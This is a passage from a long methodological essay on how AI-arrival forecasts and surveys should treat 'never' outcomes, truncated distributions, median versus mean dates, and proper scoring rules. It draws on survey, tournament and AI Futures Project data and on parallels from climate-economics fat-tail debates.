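People who answered for fixed years didn't need to type "never". On average they gave a 25% chance that machines could do every occupation within 50 years, which leaves 75% for later dates and "never". The gamma curve assigns all 75% to later dates. If c is the probability of "never", a modeller could multiply the curve by 1 − c, as in the cure models used for cancer patients. But three points within the next 50 years can't determine c any better than a short medical study can determine the share of patients cured, so it is better to ask respondents for c directly.

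In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a method that doesn't ask for dates. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it, then extrapolated at a constant pace. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would need another 20. The median projection was 19 years. This method produces a date for everyone who reports any progress, so it can't detect a belief that the last part of the distance is impossible to cover.

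### Two medians, 69 years apart

In the 2023 survey's best-known results, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The task question went to a random group of 1,714 people, and the occupation question went to a different random group of 774.

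Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences in the questions. Before answering about occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. These concrete examples may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so only the forecast for occupations includes the possibility that automation never happens because of war or catastrophe.

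Disruption is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The forecast for tasks reaches 80% around 2110. For the probability to be only 50% by 2116, disruption would have to prevent or delay more than a third of the arrivals, which few people seem to expect.

Forecasts also depend on whether the question fixes the years or the probabilities. The wait for a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 34 years among people asked for the probability by given years, and 17 years among those asked how long until given probabilities. Anyone who answers "how many years until a 90% chance?" with a number has accepted that the chance will reach 90%, and this may pull their other answers earlier. Nobody has tested that explanation. The AI Futures Project takes the size of these effects as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI.

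Grace explains in *FAQ* that the survey's organisers keep several versions of a question because earlier rounds showed that wording changes the answers. They ran the survey again in 2024 with almost the same questions.

### Averaging answers when some are "never"

Suppose five people each name the year in which they expect a milestone, and they answer 2032, 2038, 2050, "never" and "never".

| Treatment of the two "never" answers | Median | Mean |
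|---|---|---|
| Keep them, ranked after every date | 2050 | undefined |
| Drop them | 2038 | 2040 |
| Replace them with the year 5000 | 2050 | 3224 |
| Replace them with 100,000,000 years from now | 2050 | about 40 million years from now |

As with simulated runs, the median is the same whichever late date replaces "never", but the mean depends almost entirely on that date. Dropping the two pessimists is a form of truncation, so it makes the median too early, in this case by 12 years. If a third person switched to "never", there would be no median date, and the organisers should say so.

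A median of 2050 still doesn't show that two of the five expect no arrival. Averaging the five probabilities of arrival by each year keeps that information. If all five are certain of their answers, the average climbs to 60% in 2050 and stays there. The median of the five probabilities jumps from 0% to 100% in 2050, just as it would if all five had answered 2050.

The same choice greatly affects real answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey with several kinds of curve and two kinds of average. The paper's reconstruction of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, compared with the published 2116.

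| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, flexible curves, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 is the result of a minority of the fitted curves for occupations. Most of the curves are close to 100% by 2500, but enough remain low to hold the average down. The median is unaffected by how low they are. Adamczewski prefers the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether the analyst combines probabilities or years, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. For someone who wants to know about "never", the mean of probabilities is the better choice because it reflects a minority's doubts.

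The family of curves mattered much less. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through three points, and in the worst cases it misses one of them badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried Weibull and generalised gamma curves, a different measure of error, and flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. None of these changed the combined forecast much. But all of the curves reach 100% eventually, so the reanalysis doesn't test the assumption that everyone expects the milestone at some point.

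Another way to combine forecasts is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme views more weight. It turns forecasts of 1% and 10% into 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, while the ordinary average is a little over 5% in both cases. The method fails when someone answers "never", because a single forecast of 0% for a year makes the combined forecast for that year 0%, or undefined if someone else gives 100%. Adamczewski could use it only after clipping the probabilities, for example by raising everything below 1% to 1%, and the choice of limit had a very large effect on the result.

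### Tournaments and expert panels

The 2022 tournament that supplied the superforecasters' figures for computing costs used both main forms of question. Hadshar reports that when asked when an advanced AI would pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests, the superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120. When asked for probabilities, they put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists at 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

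To give the upper end of that interval, a forecaster had to name a year by which they were 95% sure the milestone would have been reached. Anyone who gave "never" more than 5% could not truthfully name one. The question about Bostrom left 25% for later dates and "never" combined, and nobody had to divide it between the two. The milestones differ too much for the two results to show how much this difference affected the forecasts.

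A survey after the tournament used a third definition, under which cheap AI must be able to fully replace human labour or change the economy as much as that would. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, lower than the chance the group had given of Bostrom's verdict coming by 2050. Changing the definition can evidently affect a forecast more than adding twenty years.

Since 2025 the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, has run *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, which surveys experts and the public every month. Many of its questions ask for a quantity in a fixed year, so they don't need a "never" answer. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, panelists forecast what share of large technology companies' new hires would have a year's experience or less in 2026, 2030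 and 2040. Somebody who thinks AI will never replace junior staff can forecast no change.

Other questions ask for a probability. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about science in August and September 2025. One asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. A panelist who thought this would never happen could answer 0%, but might have left the answer blank if the question had asked for a year.

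LEAP's question about general progress was less successful. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, with no option for progress slower than the slow scenario. Even in that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panelists who expected less had to treat "slow" as the closest match.

The experts also predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and on average they expected 23% to choose "rapid". The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as someone who is 51% sure.

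### Open ranges on Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, whoever writes a numerical or date question sets a range and makes each end open or closed. If an end is closed, forecasters must keep all their probability inside it. If it is open, they can put some of it past the edge, and the site stores the amount outside as a single total. If the answer falls beyond the edge, forecasters' scores depend on that total, not on how far out they thought the answer would be.

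Metaculus' *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours* asks how much earlier than the public announcement historians will decide that the first AGI came online. The range ends at 10,000 hours (about 14 months), but forecasters can also put probability above that limit. The combined forecast from 60 people has a median of 1,210 hours (50 days) and an upper quartile of 5,320 hours. It puts 16.8% of the probability above 10,000 hours, so the 90th percentile is also above that limit, and the page correctly gives no value for it.

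This 16.8% doesn't include any chance that AGI never arrives, because the question is about what happens after AGI becomes known. On a question about the date of AGI, an open upper end would combine late arrival with "never". If the range ended in 2100, a forecaster who is sure AGI will arrive in 2110 and one who is sure it is impossible would both put 100% after 2100. The open end lets both express their doubt that AGI will arrive by 2100, but only a separate question can tell their views apart.

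### Recommended wording

A survey that needs a probability of "never" should ask for it directly, after defining the milestone:

> Divide 100% among these six outcomes: the milestone is first reached by the end of 2030, from 2031 to 2040, from 2041 to 2060, from 2061 to 2100, or after 2100, or it is never reached. "Never" means at no time, however distant, and includes cases where war, catastrophe or a ban prevents it.

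A follow-up question separates prevention from technical failure:

> Suppose that no war, catastrophe or ban ever stops AI research. What would your probability of "never" be then?

The form should show a running total, as Müller and Bostrom's did for a question about the effects of superintelligence, where the total appeared in red until it reached 100%. Analysts can then average the probabilities for each period without fitting a curve or choosing a number to stand for "never".

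Some users will want exact years. For them, the survey can add a conditional question:

> Assuming the milestone is reached at some point, by what year is there a 50% chance that it has been reached?

A median year that assumes the event will happen needs converting before it can be compared with an unconditional forecast. If a respondent gives "never" a 20% chance, that median is the year by which the overall chance of the event reaches 40%, which is half of the remaining 80%.

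A list of periods may influence people's answers, just as fixed years did in the 2023 survey. Organisers can check this by giving a random half of the sample a different list, for instance one ending in 2200 instead of 2100, and comparing the average probability of "never" between the two halves. They should also publish how many people left each question blank.

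## Reporting and scoring a forecast when some of it has no date

The conversion from a conditional median also works in reverse. If p is the probability of "never", the year by which the overall chance of arrival reaches q is the year by which the conditional chance, the one that assumes arrival, reaches

q / (1 − p)

If the probability of "never", p, is 20%, the overall median is the 62.5th percentile of the dated outcomes (50 / 80). The same calculation gives 112.5% for the overall 90th percentile, so that percentile has no date. An overall forecast has no date for any percentile above 1 − p, which is 80% here.

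Suppose a forecaster gives "never" a 20% probability and spreads the other 80% evenly over the next 20 years. Assuming the event happens, the median is 10 years and the 90th percentile is 18. Without that assumption, the median is 12.5 years and there is no 90th percentile.

### Truncated models assume arrival

Let R be the requirement in the running example and C the supply ceiling. The chance of arrival by year t, assuming that the milestone arrives at all, is

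P(R ≤ supply in year t) / P(R ≤ C)

Truncating the requirement distribution at C gives the same result as conditioning on arrival, so a truncated forecast is conditional even if the modeller doesn't say so. After five years, for example, both give 44.1 / 82.3, or 53.6%. Readers can recover the overall forecast by multiplying every probability by 1 − p, but only if the modeller has published p.

The match is exact only if every run has the same ceiling. In the earlier case with equal chances of a 10^34 or a 10^38 FLOP ceiling, low-ceiling runs get a date less often, so they make up 41% of the dated runs. If the modeller truncates each half at its own ceiling and mixes them equally, the low-ceiling runs keep a weight of 50% and the forecast comes out too early. It is safer to simulate without truncating and then set aside the runs without a date.

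### Why there is no average date

The mean date is undefined when some runs have no date. If the modeller treats "never" as an infinite wait, the mean is infinite, however small the probability of "never" is.

The mean wait can be infinite even when arrival is certain. In Davidson's calendar-year model with no weight on "impossible", the chance of still waiting after n years is (N − 1) / (N − 1 + n). The mean wait is the sum of these chances over every n, and it grows without limit because the chances shrink only roughly in proportion to 1/n. The formula for Lindy's Law, a / (a + t), also gives an infinite mean.

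The median and the undated share together are usually a good replacement. Someone who needs an average, perhaps for a cost calculation, can use the mean wait within a fixed window. In the running example the dated runs average 4.7 years, so with a window of 20 years the mean is

0.823 × 4.7 + 0.177 × 20 = 7.4 years

With a 100-year window, the clipped mean is 21.6. Reporting this figure is fine as long as the window appears beside it.

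The most likely single year is a poor substitute for the median. Truncation doesn't move the peak of the curve, and even a forecast with 90% on "never" has a peak. The peak can also be well before the median. In Lifland's revised benchmarks-and-gaps model from May 2025, 2027 and 2028 were about tied as the most likely year for the superhuman coder to arrive, but the median was March 2030.

### Upper limits in the AI 2027 forecast

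Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 results table gives each forecast as a median followed by an 80% interval in brackets, with the 90th percentile as the upper limit. Late or missing dates matter most in these rows. The last column combines the forecasts of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to >2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to >2050) |
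| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | none | none |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to >2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to >2050) |

An upper limit of ">2050" means that more than 10% of the probability falls after 2050 or on no date. The median shows that this share is below half, but it could be 11% or 45%. Also reporting the chance of arrival by 2050 would have given the exact share.

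Lifland's all-things-considered forecast originally had an upper limit of 2050, meaning a 90% chance of a superhuman coder by then. Four days after publication, he changed the limit to ">2050", which puts the chance by 2050 below 90% but doesn't show how far below. The correction note gives no cause. One easy way to make this kind of mistake is to treat the last year of a simulation or chart as the 90th percentile.

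The upper limit of 2095 comes from a different forecast, the revised benchmarks-and-gaps model, so it can't be used to fill in the corrected entry. We also can't tell from it how much the revision lengthened that model's tail, because the April limit could have been 2051 or 2150. But because 2095 is a date at the 90th percentile, the revised model's probability of "never" is at most 10%, whereas ">2050" is compatible with a much higher probability.

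An interval that ends in ">2050" is also hard to check. If the first superhuman coder arrived in 2060, nobody could say whether that date fell inside Lifland's 80% interval.

### From December 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project's later forecasts give dates at all three percentiles. The August 2026 figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). All the rows are for the full automation of coding.

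| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |

All three forecasters therefore give "never" at most 10%, but the percentiles don't show how they divide the last 10% between late dates and no date.

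That division strongly affects the late percentiles. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of the 10 percentage points after 2085 in Lifland's December forecast were on "never". Dropping the "never" outcomes would make the old 85.5th percentile the new 90th. On a log-normal curve through his median and 90th percentile, that is around 2066, nineteen years earlier than 2085. The median would move only about eight months earlier, and the chance of arrival by 2050 would rise from 78% to 82%.

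The curve is nearly flat at the 90th percentile, so a small change in probability moves that percentile by many years. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave a related reason why later forecasts may become less certain: growth in computation and staff slows the further ahead the model runs, which spreads the uncertainty over more years.

Readers should also infer only so much from a year like 2070. The AI Futures Project applies Lindy's Law to trends, expecting each to last about as long again as it already has. METR's time-horizon trend goes back to 2019, and the project "wouldn't dream" of confidently extrapolating it for thirty years, although the simulations run into the 2050s and beyond. The month in "October 2070" is certainly false precision. Halstead's account of his own adjustments is easier to interpret. He lowered the model's probability of automated coding by January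 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

The August update also redefined the forecasts to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes bans and deliberate slowdowns. Before that, the project's supporting material implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Some of Lifland's move from 2085 to 2070 could therefore come from the new definition rather than from new evidence about AI.

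By November the forecasters had switched to fixed dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz put the chance of such an AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Both forecasts concern the same milestone and year, so their disagreement is much easier to see than it would be in two medians with different assumptions about "never".

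### Showing the undated runs

The August chart plots the probability density for each forecaster. On a density plot, undated runs and any dated runs beyond the end of the axis show up only as missing area, which readers can't judge by eye. A cumulative plot is better because the curve visibly levels off. In the running example, it would rise to 82.3% in year nine and stay there, and the modeller could print "no date: 17.7%" beside the flat part.

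The label for undated runs should match what the simulation can establish. "After 2100 or never" suits runs that end in 2100 while supply is still growing, and "never under this model's assumptions" suits runs in which supply has stopped growing for good. If the code records which label applies to each undated run, the chart can show a separate total for each.

Some models are designed so that no run ever reaches full automation, which leaves every run without a date for it. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), AI gets closer and closer to automating all AI research but never does, so the title gives a date for 99%. In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, the curve for automated coding levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at a finite capability level.

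A small change in the ceiling can determine whether a model gives a date for full automation. Suppose automation follows a logistic curve with ceiling U, like the one for benchmark scores, but with a measure of capability, y, in place of k(t − m). If U is 105%, the share automated reaches 100% when y is 3.0. If U is 100%, the share reaches 99% when y is 4.6 and never reaches 100%, even though the two curves are never more than five percentage points apart. METR describes its assumption as deliberately conservative, so the lack of a date for 100% isn't a finding that full automation is impossible. Anyone who quotes the model's year should also say that it is for 99% automation.

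### Scoring before anyone knows about "never"

No finite wait can confirm a forecast of "never", though an arrival would refute it. The model behind the December forecast can still be tested every year, because it gives a probability of arrival by each year, and we can score that probability when the year ends. This answers a reader who asked whether the model would be untestable until the end of 2031 or the arrival of automated coding, whichever came first.

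The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the milestone has arrived and 0 if it hasn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(x), where x is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scores, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

A forecaster gives "never" a 20% probability and spreads the other 80% evenly over 20 years. We can compare this forecast with a truncated version of it.

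| Chance of arrival within | Open-tailed | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 25% |
| 10 years | 40% | 50% |
| 15 years | 60% | 75% |
| 20 years | 80% | 100% |

If the milestone hasn't arrived after 15 years, the open-tailed forecast gets a Brier score of 0.6², or 0.36, for that date, and the truncated one gets 0.75², or 0.56. If it has arrived, they get 0.16 and 0.06.

The logarithmic score is harsher at year 20. If the milestone still hasn't arrived, the open-tailed forecast scores −ln(0.2), or 1.6. The truncated forecast gave this outcome no probability, so it gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. If the milestone had arrived by year 20, the truncated forecast would have scored a perfect 0 and the open-tailed one 0.22.

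### Scoring the whole curve within a window

Scores at four dates ignore what happens between them. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this by adding up the Brier score over every date. If F(t) is the forecast chance of arrival by time t, and the milestone arrives at time T, the score is

∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ T])² dt

where 1[t ≥ T] is 0 before the arrival and 1 afterwards.

Without an end date, this score is infinite for any forecast with an undated share p if the milestone arrives. F(t) stays at least p below 1, so each year after the arrival adds at least p² to the total. A forecaster who gave "never" 1% would get an infinite score if the milestone arrived next year.

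The remedy is to integrate only up to a fixed date, L. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, the score is the integral of F(t)² up to L, and nobody has to decide whether the milestone is late or impossible. The score remains proper within the window, provided the organisers choose L in advance. A forecaster's beliefs about later dates don't affect the score.

The next table applies a 20-year window to the two forecasts and gives their average Brier scores over the four dates. The CRPS is in years.

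| Outcome | Brier, open-tailed | Brier, truncated | CRPS, open-tailed | CRPS, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival after 7 years | 0.15 | 0.09 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Arrival after 12 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Arrival after 17 years | 0.15 | 0.22 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| No arrival within 20 years | 0.30 | 0.47 | 4.3 | 6.7 |

The truncated forecast gets a better CRPS whenever the milestone arrives within about 12.7 years. If the open-tailed forecast is exactly right, there is a 51% chance of that, so truncation would score better about half the time even though it is a mistake. Its losses would be larger on average than its gains, but a single milestone is too little to judge a forecaster by. Scoring the forecast at many dates for the same milestone doesn't solve the problem, because one early arrival improves the truncated forecast's score at several of those dates at once.

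Organisers need to score forecasters on many different milestones, including some that fail to arrive. If they score only the milestones that have arrived, they truncate the record just as the modeller truncated the forecast, and they favour whoever gave "never" the lowest probability.

### What early results can test

Few milestones have resolved, which is a reason to score intermediate predictions too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared measurable quantities with their scenario and found that progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's move from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. This range does not account for slower growth in computing power and staff.

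This is a useful check on speed, but dividing a dated scenario by a pace only gives another dated scenario, so it can't show how much probability should have no date. Most short-term records can't show that either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Their record is a reason to doubt their growth rates, but it is weaker evidence about "never", because someone can underestimate this year's models and still be right that a necessary ability will stay out of reach.

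A forecast that states a probability for an intermediate result can be scored with a proper scoring rule. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues reported that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive they had, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by that month. They then estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that the factor was 1.7. If that estimate is right, the model's logarithmic score is at least 3.2, where lower is better and a 50% forecast scores 0.7. But METR's range for the total speed-up was 1.3 to 3, so the outcome is uncertain, and a fair score would have to average over the possible outcomes.

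If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, a forecast that assumes no slowdown shouldn't lose points for the delay. But forecasters shouldn't be able to blame every miss on a minor rule, so the organisers should write down beforehand what would void a question, such as a binding limit on training runs that lasts more than six months. They should also keep the scores from dates before the slowdown began.

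### A minimum standard

A published forecast should give at least five things:

- the last date that the simulation or question covers
- the share of probability with no date by then
- what that share means: late, impossible, out of reach of supply, prevented, or some mixture
- the events and technical assumptions on which the forecast depends
- the chance of arrival by several fixed years, which stay the same from one update to the next

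The median and other percentiles can accompany these, with "no date" written out wherever it applies. For the running example, the whole report fits in a short paragraph:

> The simulation covers 20 years. In 17.7% of runs the milestone has no date because it needs more than 10^36 FLOP, the level at which supply permanently stops growing. A longer simulation would not change this share. The forecast assumes that supply grows tenfold a year until it reaches that level, that no new method lowers the requirement, and that no war, catastrophe or ban intervenes. The chance of arrival is 22.7% within 3 years, 44.1% within 5, 65.5% within 7, and 82.3% within 9, with no further increase by year 20. The median is 5.5 years, and the 90th percentile has no date.

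## Testing whether a bound or a "never" mass drives the result

A forecast can meet that reporting standard and still depend on one poorly supported number. The running example's report gives the supply ceiling of 10^36 FLOP, but it doesn't show how much the forecast would change with a different ceiling. The modeller can find out by changing one limit at a time and rerunning the model.

### The test, step by step

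1. List every limit in the model, the code and the written assumptions.
2. Run the model unchanged and record the median, the 90th percentile, the chance of arrival by several fixed years and the share with no date.
3. Move each limit alone, in both directions, and put it back before moving the next.
4. Replace each truncation with an open tail.
5. Raise and lower the probability of "never", keeping everything else in proportion.
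6. Record the same outputs after every run.

Listing the limits takes the most care, because many don't look like limits. Searching the code for "min", "max", "clip" and "truncate" finds the obvious ones. Less obvious ones include the last year of the simulation, any curve that flattens out, and the handling of missing values. For example, pandas, a Python library for data tables, skips missing values by default when it calculates a median, so a modeller who stores undated runs as missing values accidentally truncates the forecast.

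Fixing an uncertain input at one value can also act as a hidden limit on a forecast. To estimate how many parameters a transformative model would have, Cotra divided the model's FLOP per second by about 30. She thought anything from 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second was possible, but used a single ratio for simplicity. Because training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, the ends of that range, which the forecast omits, would lower the training requirement by 1.2 orders of magnitude or raise it by 2.

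Each change to a limit should be as large as the modeller's uncertainty about it. Raising a ceiling of 10^36 FLOP by 10% adds only 0.04 orders of magnitude, so almost any model would pass that test. Reusing the same random draws in every run also helps keep sampling noise from being mistaken for an effect of the change.

Here is the test on the running example, with one change per row.

| Change | Median | 90th percentile | Arrival within 5 years | Arrival within 20 years |
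|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 years | no date | 44.1% | 82.3% |
| Supply ceiling at 10^34 FLOP | 5.5 years | no date | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| Supply ceiling at 10^38 FLOP | 5.5 years | 10.4 years | 44.1% | 92.5% |
| Requirement truncated at 10^36 FLOP | 4.7 years | 7.9 years | 53.6% | 100% |
| Requirement truncated at 10^41 FLOP | 5.5 years | no date | 44.7% | 83.4% |
| Another 10% on "never" | 6.0 years | no date | 39.7% | 74.1% |

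Moving the supply ceiling changes only the late part of the forecast. Putting more probability on "never" lowers the chance of arrival by the same proportion at every date. Truncating the requirement at 10^36 FLOP also affects every date.

A limit matters if moving it within its plausible range changes an output enough to change a reader's decision. For example, the supply ceiling matters a great deal to someone planning for the 90th percentile, but not to someone who needs only the median.

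If loosening a limit doesn't change the forecast, the limit may not matter, or another limit may be masking its effect. In the example, the shape of the requirement distribution above 10^36 FLOP doesn't affect any date, but only because supply never reaches that level. After testing each limit alone, the modeller should therefore loosen together any pairs that are likely to mask each other.

### The biological anchors forecast, reweighted

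Cotra's forecast put 10% of its weight beyond all six hypotheses. Raising this to 25%, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, multiplies every probability of arrival by 0.75 / 0.9, or about 0.83.

| Output | 10% beyond all hypotheses | 25% beyond all hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2031 | 10% | 8% |
| Chance by 2052 | 50% | 42% |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 65% |
| Median | 2052 | between about 2057 and 2069 |
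| Year by which the chance reaches 75% | before 2100 | none this century |

The new median is the year in which the original forecast reached 60%, because 0.83 × 60% is 50%. The original probability was rising by about two percentage points a year around 2050, and at that rate it would reach 60% in 2057. A straight line from 50% in 2052 to 78% in 2100 reaches 60% in 2069. The actual curve flattened over that period, so the new median lies between 2057 and 2069.

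The median therefore moves 5 to 17 years later, although spending, hardware and algorithms grow as before. The year by which the chance reaches 10% moves by only about a year. If the weight beyond all hypotheses rises above 42%, the forecast has no median this century.

Astral Codex Ten tried a looser test in 2022, changing many inputs at once. It cut the limit on spending from 1% of national output to 0.1%, cut economic growth from 3% to 2%, and assumed that the price of computation would halve every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5. It also assumed faster algorithmic progress and changed the weights on the hypotheses. The median moved to about 2065, and Astral Codex Ten concluded that the changes "don't really do much".

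That conclusion holds for the inputs combined but not for each one separately, because faster algorithms offset some of the delay from lower spending and slower hardware. The new weights also add up to 100%, so the test removed the 10% beyond all hypotheses. That change alone would have moved the median about two years earlier.

### Why averages are more exposed than medians

The mean depends on the date the modeller assigns to the undated runs, but the median stays the same as long as that date is later than the median.

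The problem is worse when the forecast is used to calculate expected costs. Suppose each doubling in the size of a disaster cuts its probability to a quarter but multiplies its cost by five. Each doubling then adds 25% more to the expected cost than the previous one, so the total depends mostly on the largest size the modeller includes.

The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Nobody has observed enough extreme outcomes to know how spread out the possibilities are. Even if outcomes follow a normal distribution, uncertainty about its standard deviation produces a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. An extra unit of consumption is also worth far more to people who have almost nothing left. In Weitzman's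 model, its value rises exponentially with the scale of the disaster, which outweighs the falling probability and makes the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption infinite.

To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die. With his preferred setting for risk aversion, and current consumption equal to 1,

D = 1 / (1 + λ)

where λ is how much a society would pay, in units of yearly consumption per person, to reduce its risk of destruction. If λ is 100, D is about 1% of current consumption, and if λ is 1,000, it is about 0.1%. Extra consumption is worth 1/D² times as much at the minimum as it is today, so lowering the minimum tenfold makes the worst case count a hundred times as much. Nobody knows λ to within a factor of ten. Weitzman concluded that such results depend on "obscure bounds, truncations" and similar devices that modellers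 don't really understand.

### The 10°C cutoff

The US government has used a bound of this kind in estimating the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more unit of carbon dioxide. An important input is climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. According to EPA (2010), the government's working group fitted four types of curve to the same three conditions: a median of 3°C, a two-thirds chance of 2°C to 4.5°C, and no chance of a value below 0°C or above 10°C.

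All four curves have the same median, but their averages range from 3.07°C to 3.50°C and their 95th percentiles from 5.2°C to 7.1°C. The group chose the curve with the longest upper tail, partly because it was the only one based on a theory of how the climate responds. In that theory, climate sensitivity is

S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

where g measures how strongly warming causes further warming and has a normal distribution. As g approaches 1, S grows without limit.

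The three conditions imply that g has a mean of about 0.62 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. If we keep that curve and move only the upper cutoff, we get these results.

| Cutoff | Probability discarded | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 8% | 3.0°C | 3.5°C | 7.1°C |
| 20°C | 4% | 3.1°C | 3.9°C | 9.1°C |
| 50°C | 3% | 3.1°C | 4.3°C | 10.4°C |

The median barely moves, while the mean keeps rising and would be infinite if the modeller allowed every value of g up to 1. These are changes in climate sensitivity, not in the social cost of carbon, which also depends on how quickly the warming arrives and how much damage it does.

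Readers of the published curves could easily have missed the cutoff. Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note that their chart comparing the chosen curve with earlier studies rescales every curve to sum to 1 between 0°C and 10°C. Weitzman found that the same cutoff had lowered the upper percentiles in an international climate assessment. For one study, whose method set no meaningful upper limit, the cutoff reduced the 95th percentile from infinity to 8.2°C.

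### What changed when economists moved the bounds

In some models, moving the bound made little difference. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, describe a 2010 analysis by Costello and colleagues, who calculated how much people should pay to eliminate all climate damage. The answer stayed between 3% and 5% of consumption whether the temperature rise was capped at 20°C or 50°C.

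That result depended on a mild assumption about damage, that 11°C of warming would reduce economic output by 20%. With greater damage and more risk aversion, the answer rose to about 10% when the maximum was 45°C. Weitzman thought even 10°C to 20°C might destroy nearly everything people consume.

Calel, Stainforth and Dietz (2013), in *Tall tales and fat tails*, ran a cleaner test by keeping the distribution of climate sensitivity fixed below 4.5°C and rearranging only the 25% of probability above it, using three tail shapes. For each shape, they ran the economic model DICE 400 years ahead with 100,000 values of climate sensitivity. The table shows the benefit of a policy to limit carbon dioxide, as a percentage increase in consumption.

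| Shape of the tail | Standard damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|
| Thinnest | 0.31% | 0.47% |
| Intermediate | 0.34% | 0.75% |
| Fattest | 0.35% | 76.70% |

The tail seems unimportant under the standard damage assumption because 20°C of warming is assumed to reduce economic output by less than half, so no climate sensitivity could bring the economy close to collapse within the 400 years. A modeller who tested only the tail would have missed that its importance depends on the damage assumption.

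Newbold and Daigneault, whose work Conte and Kelly also describe, found a similar interaction. Once consumption in their model reached its minimum, the maximum temperature no longer mattered. To prevent warming, people should pay 10% of their consumption every year if the minimum is 0.5% of current consumption, but 99% if it is one ten-millionth.

Weitzman's critics mostly replied that real limits exist. Nordhaus (2010) argued that evidence about past climates gives a secure, though high, upper bound on climate sensitivity, and that the historical record of economic disasters doesn't have a fat enough tail to produce the infinite result. He also thought that governments could change course if temperatures rose unexpectedly fast. Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objected to letting the value of extra consumption grow without limit. If that value has an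 upper bound, the result is no longer infinite, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

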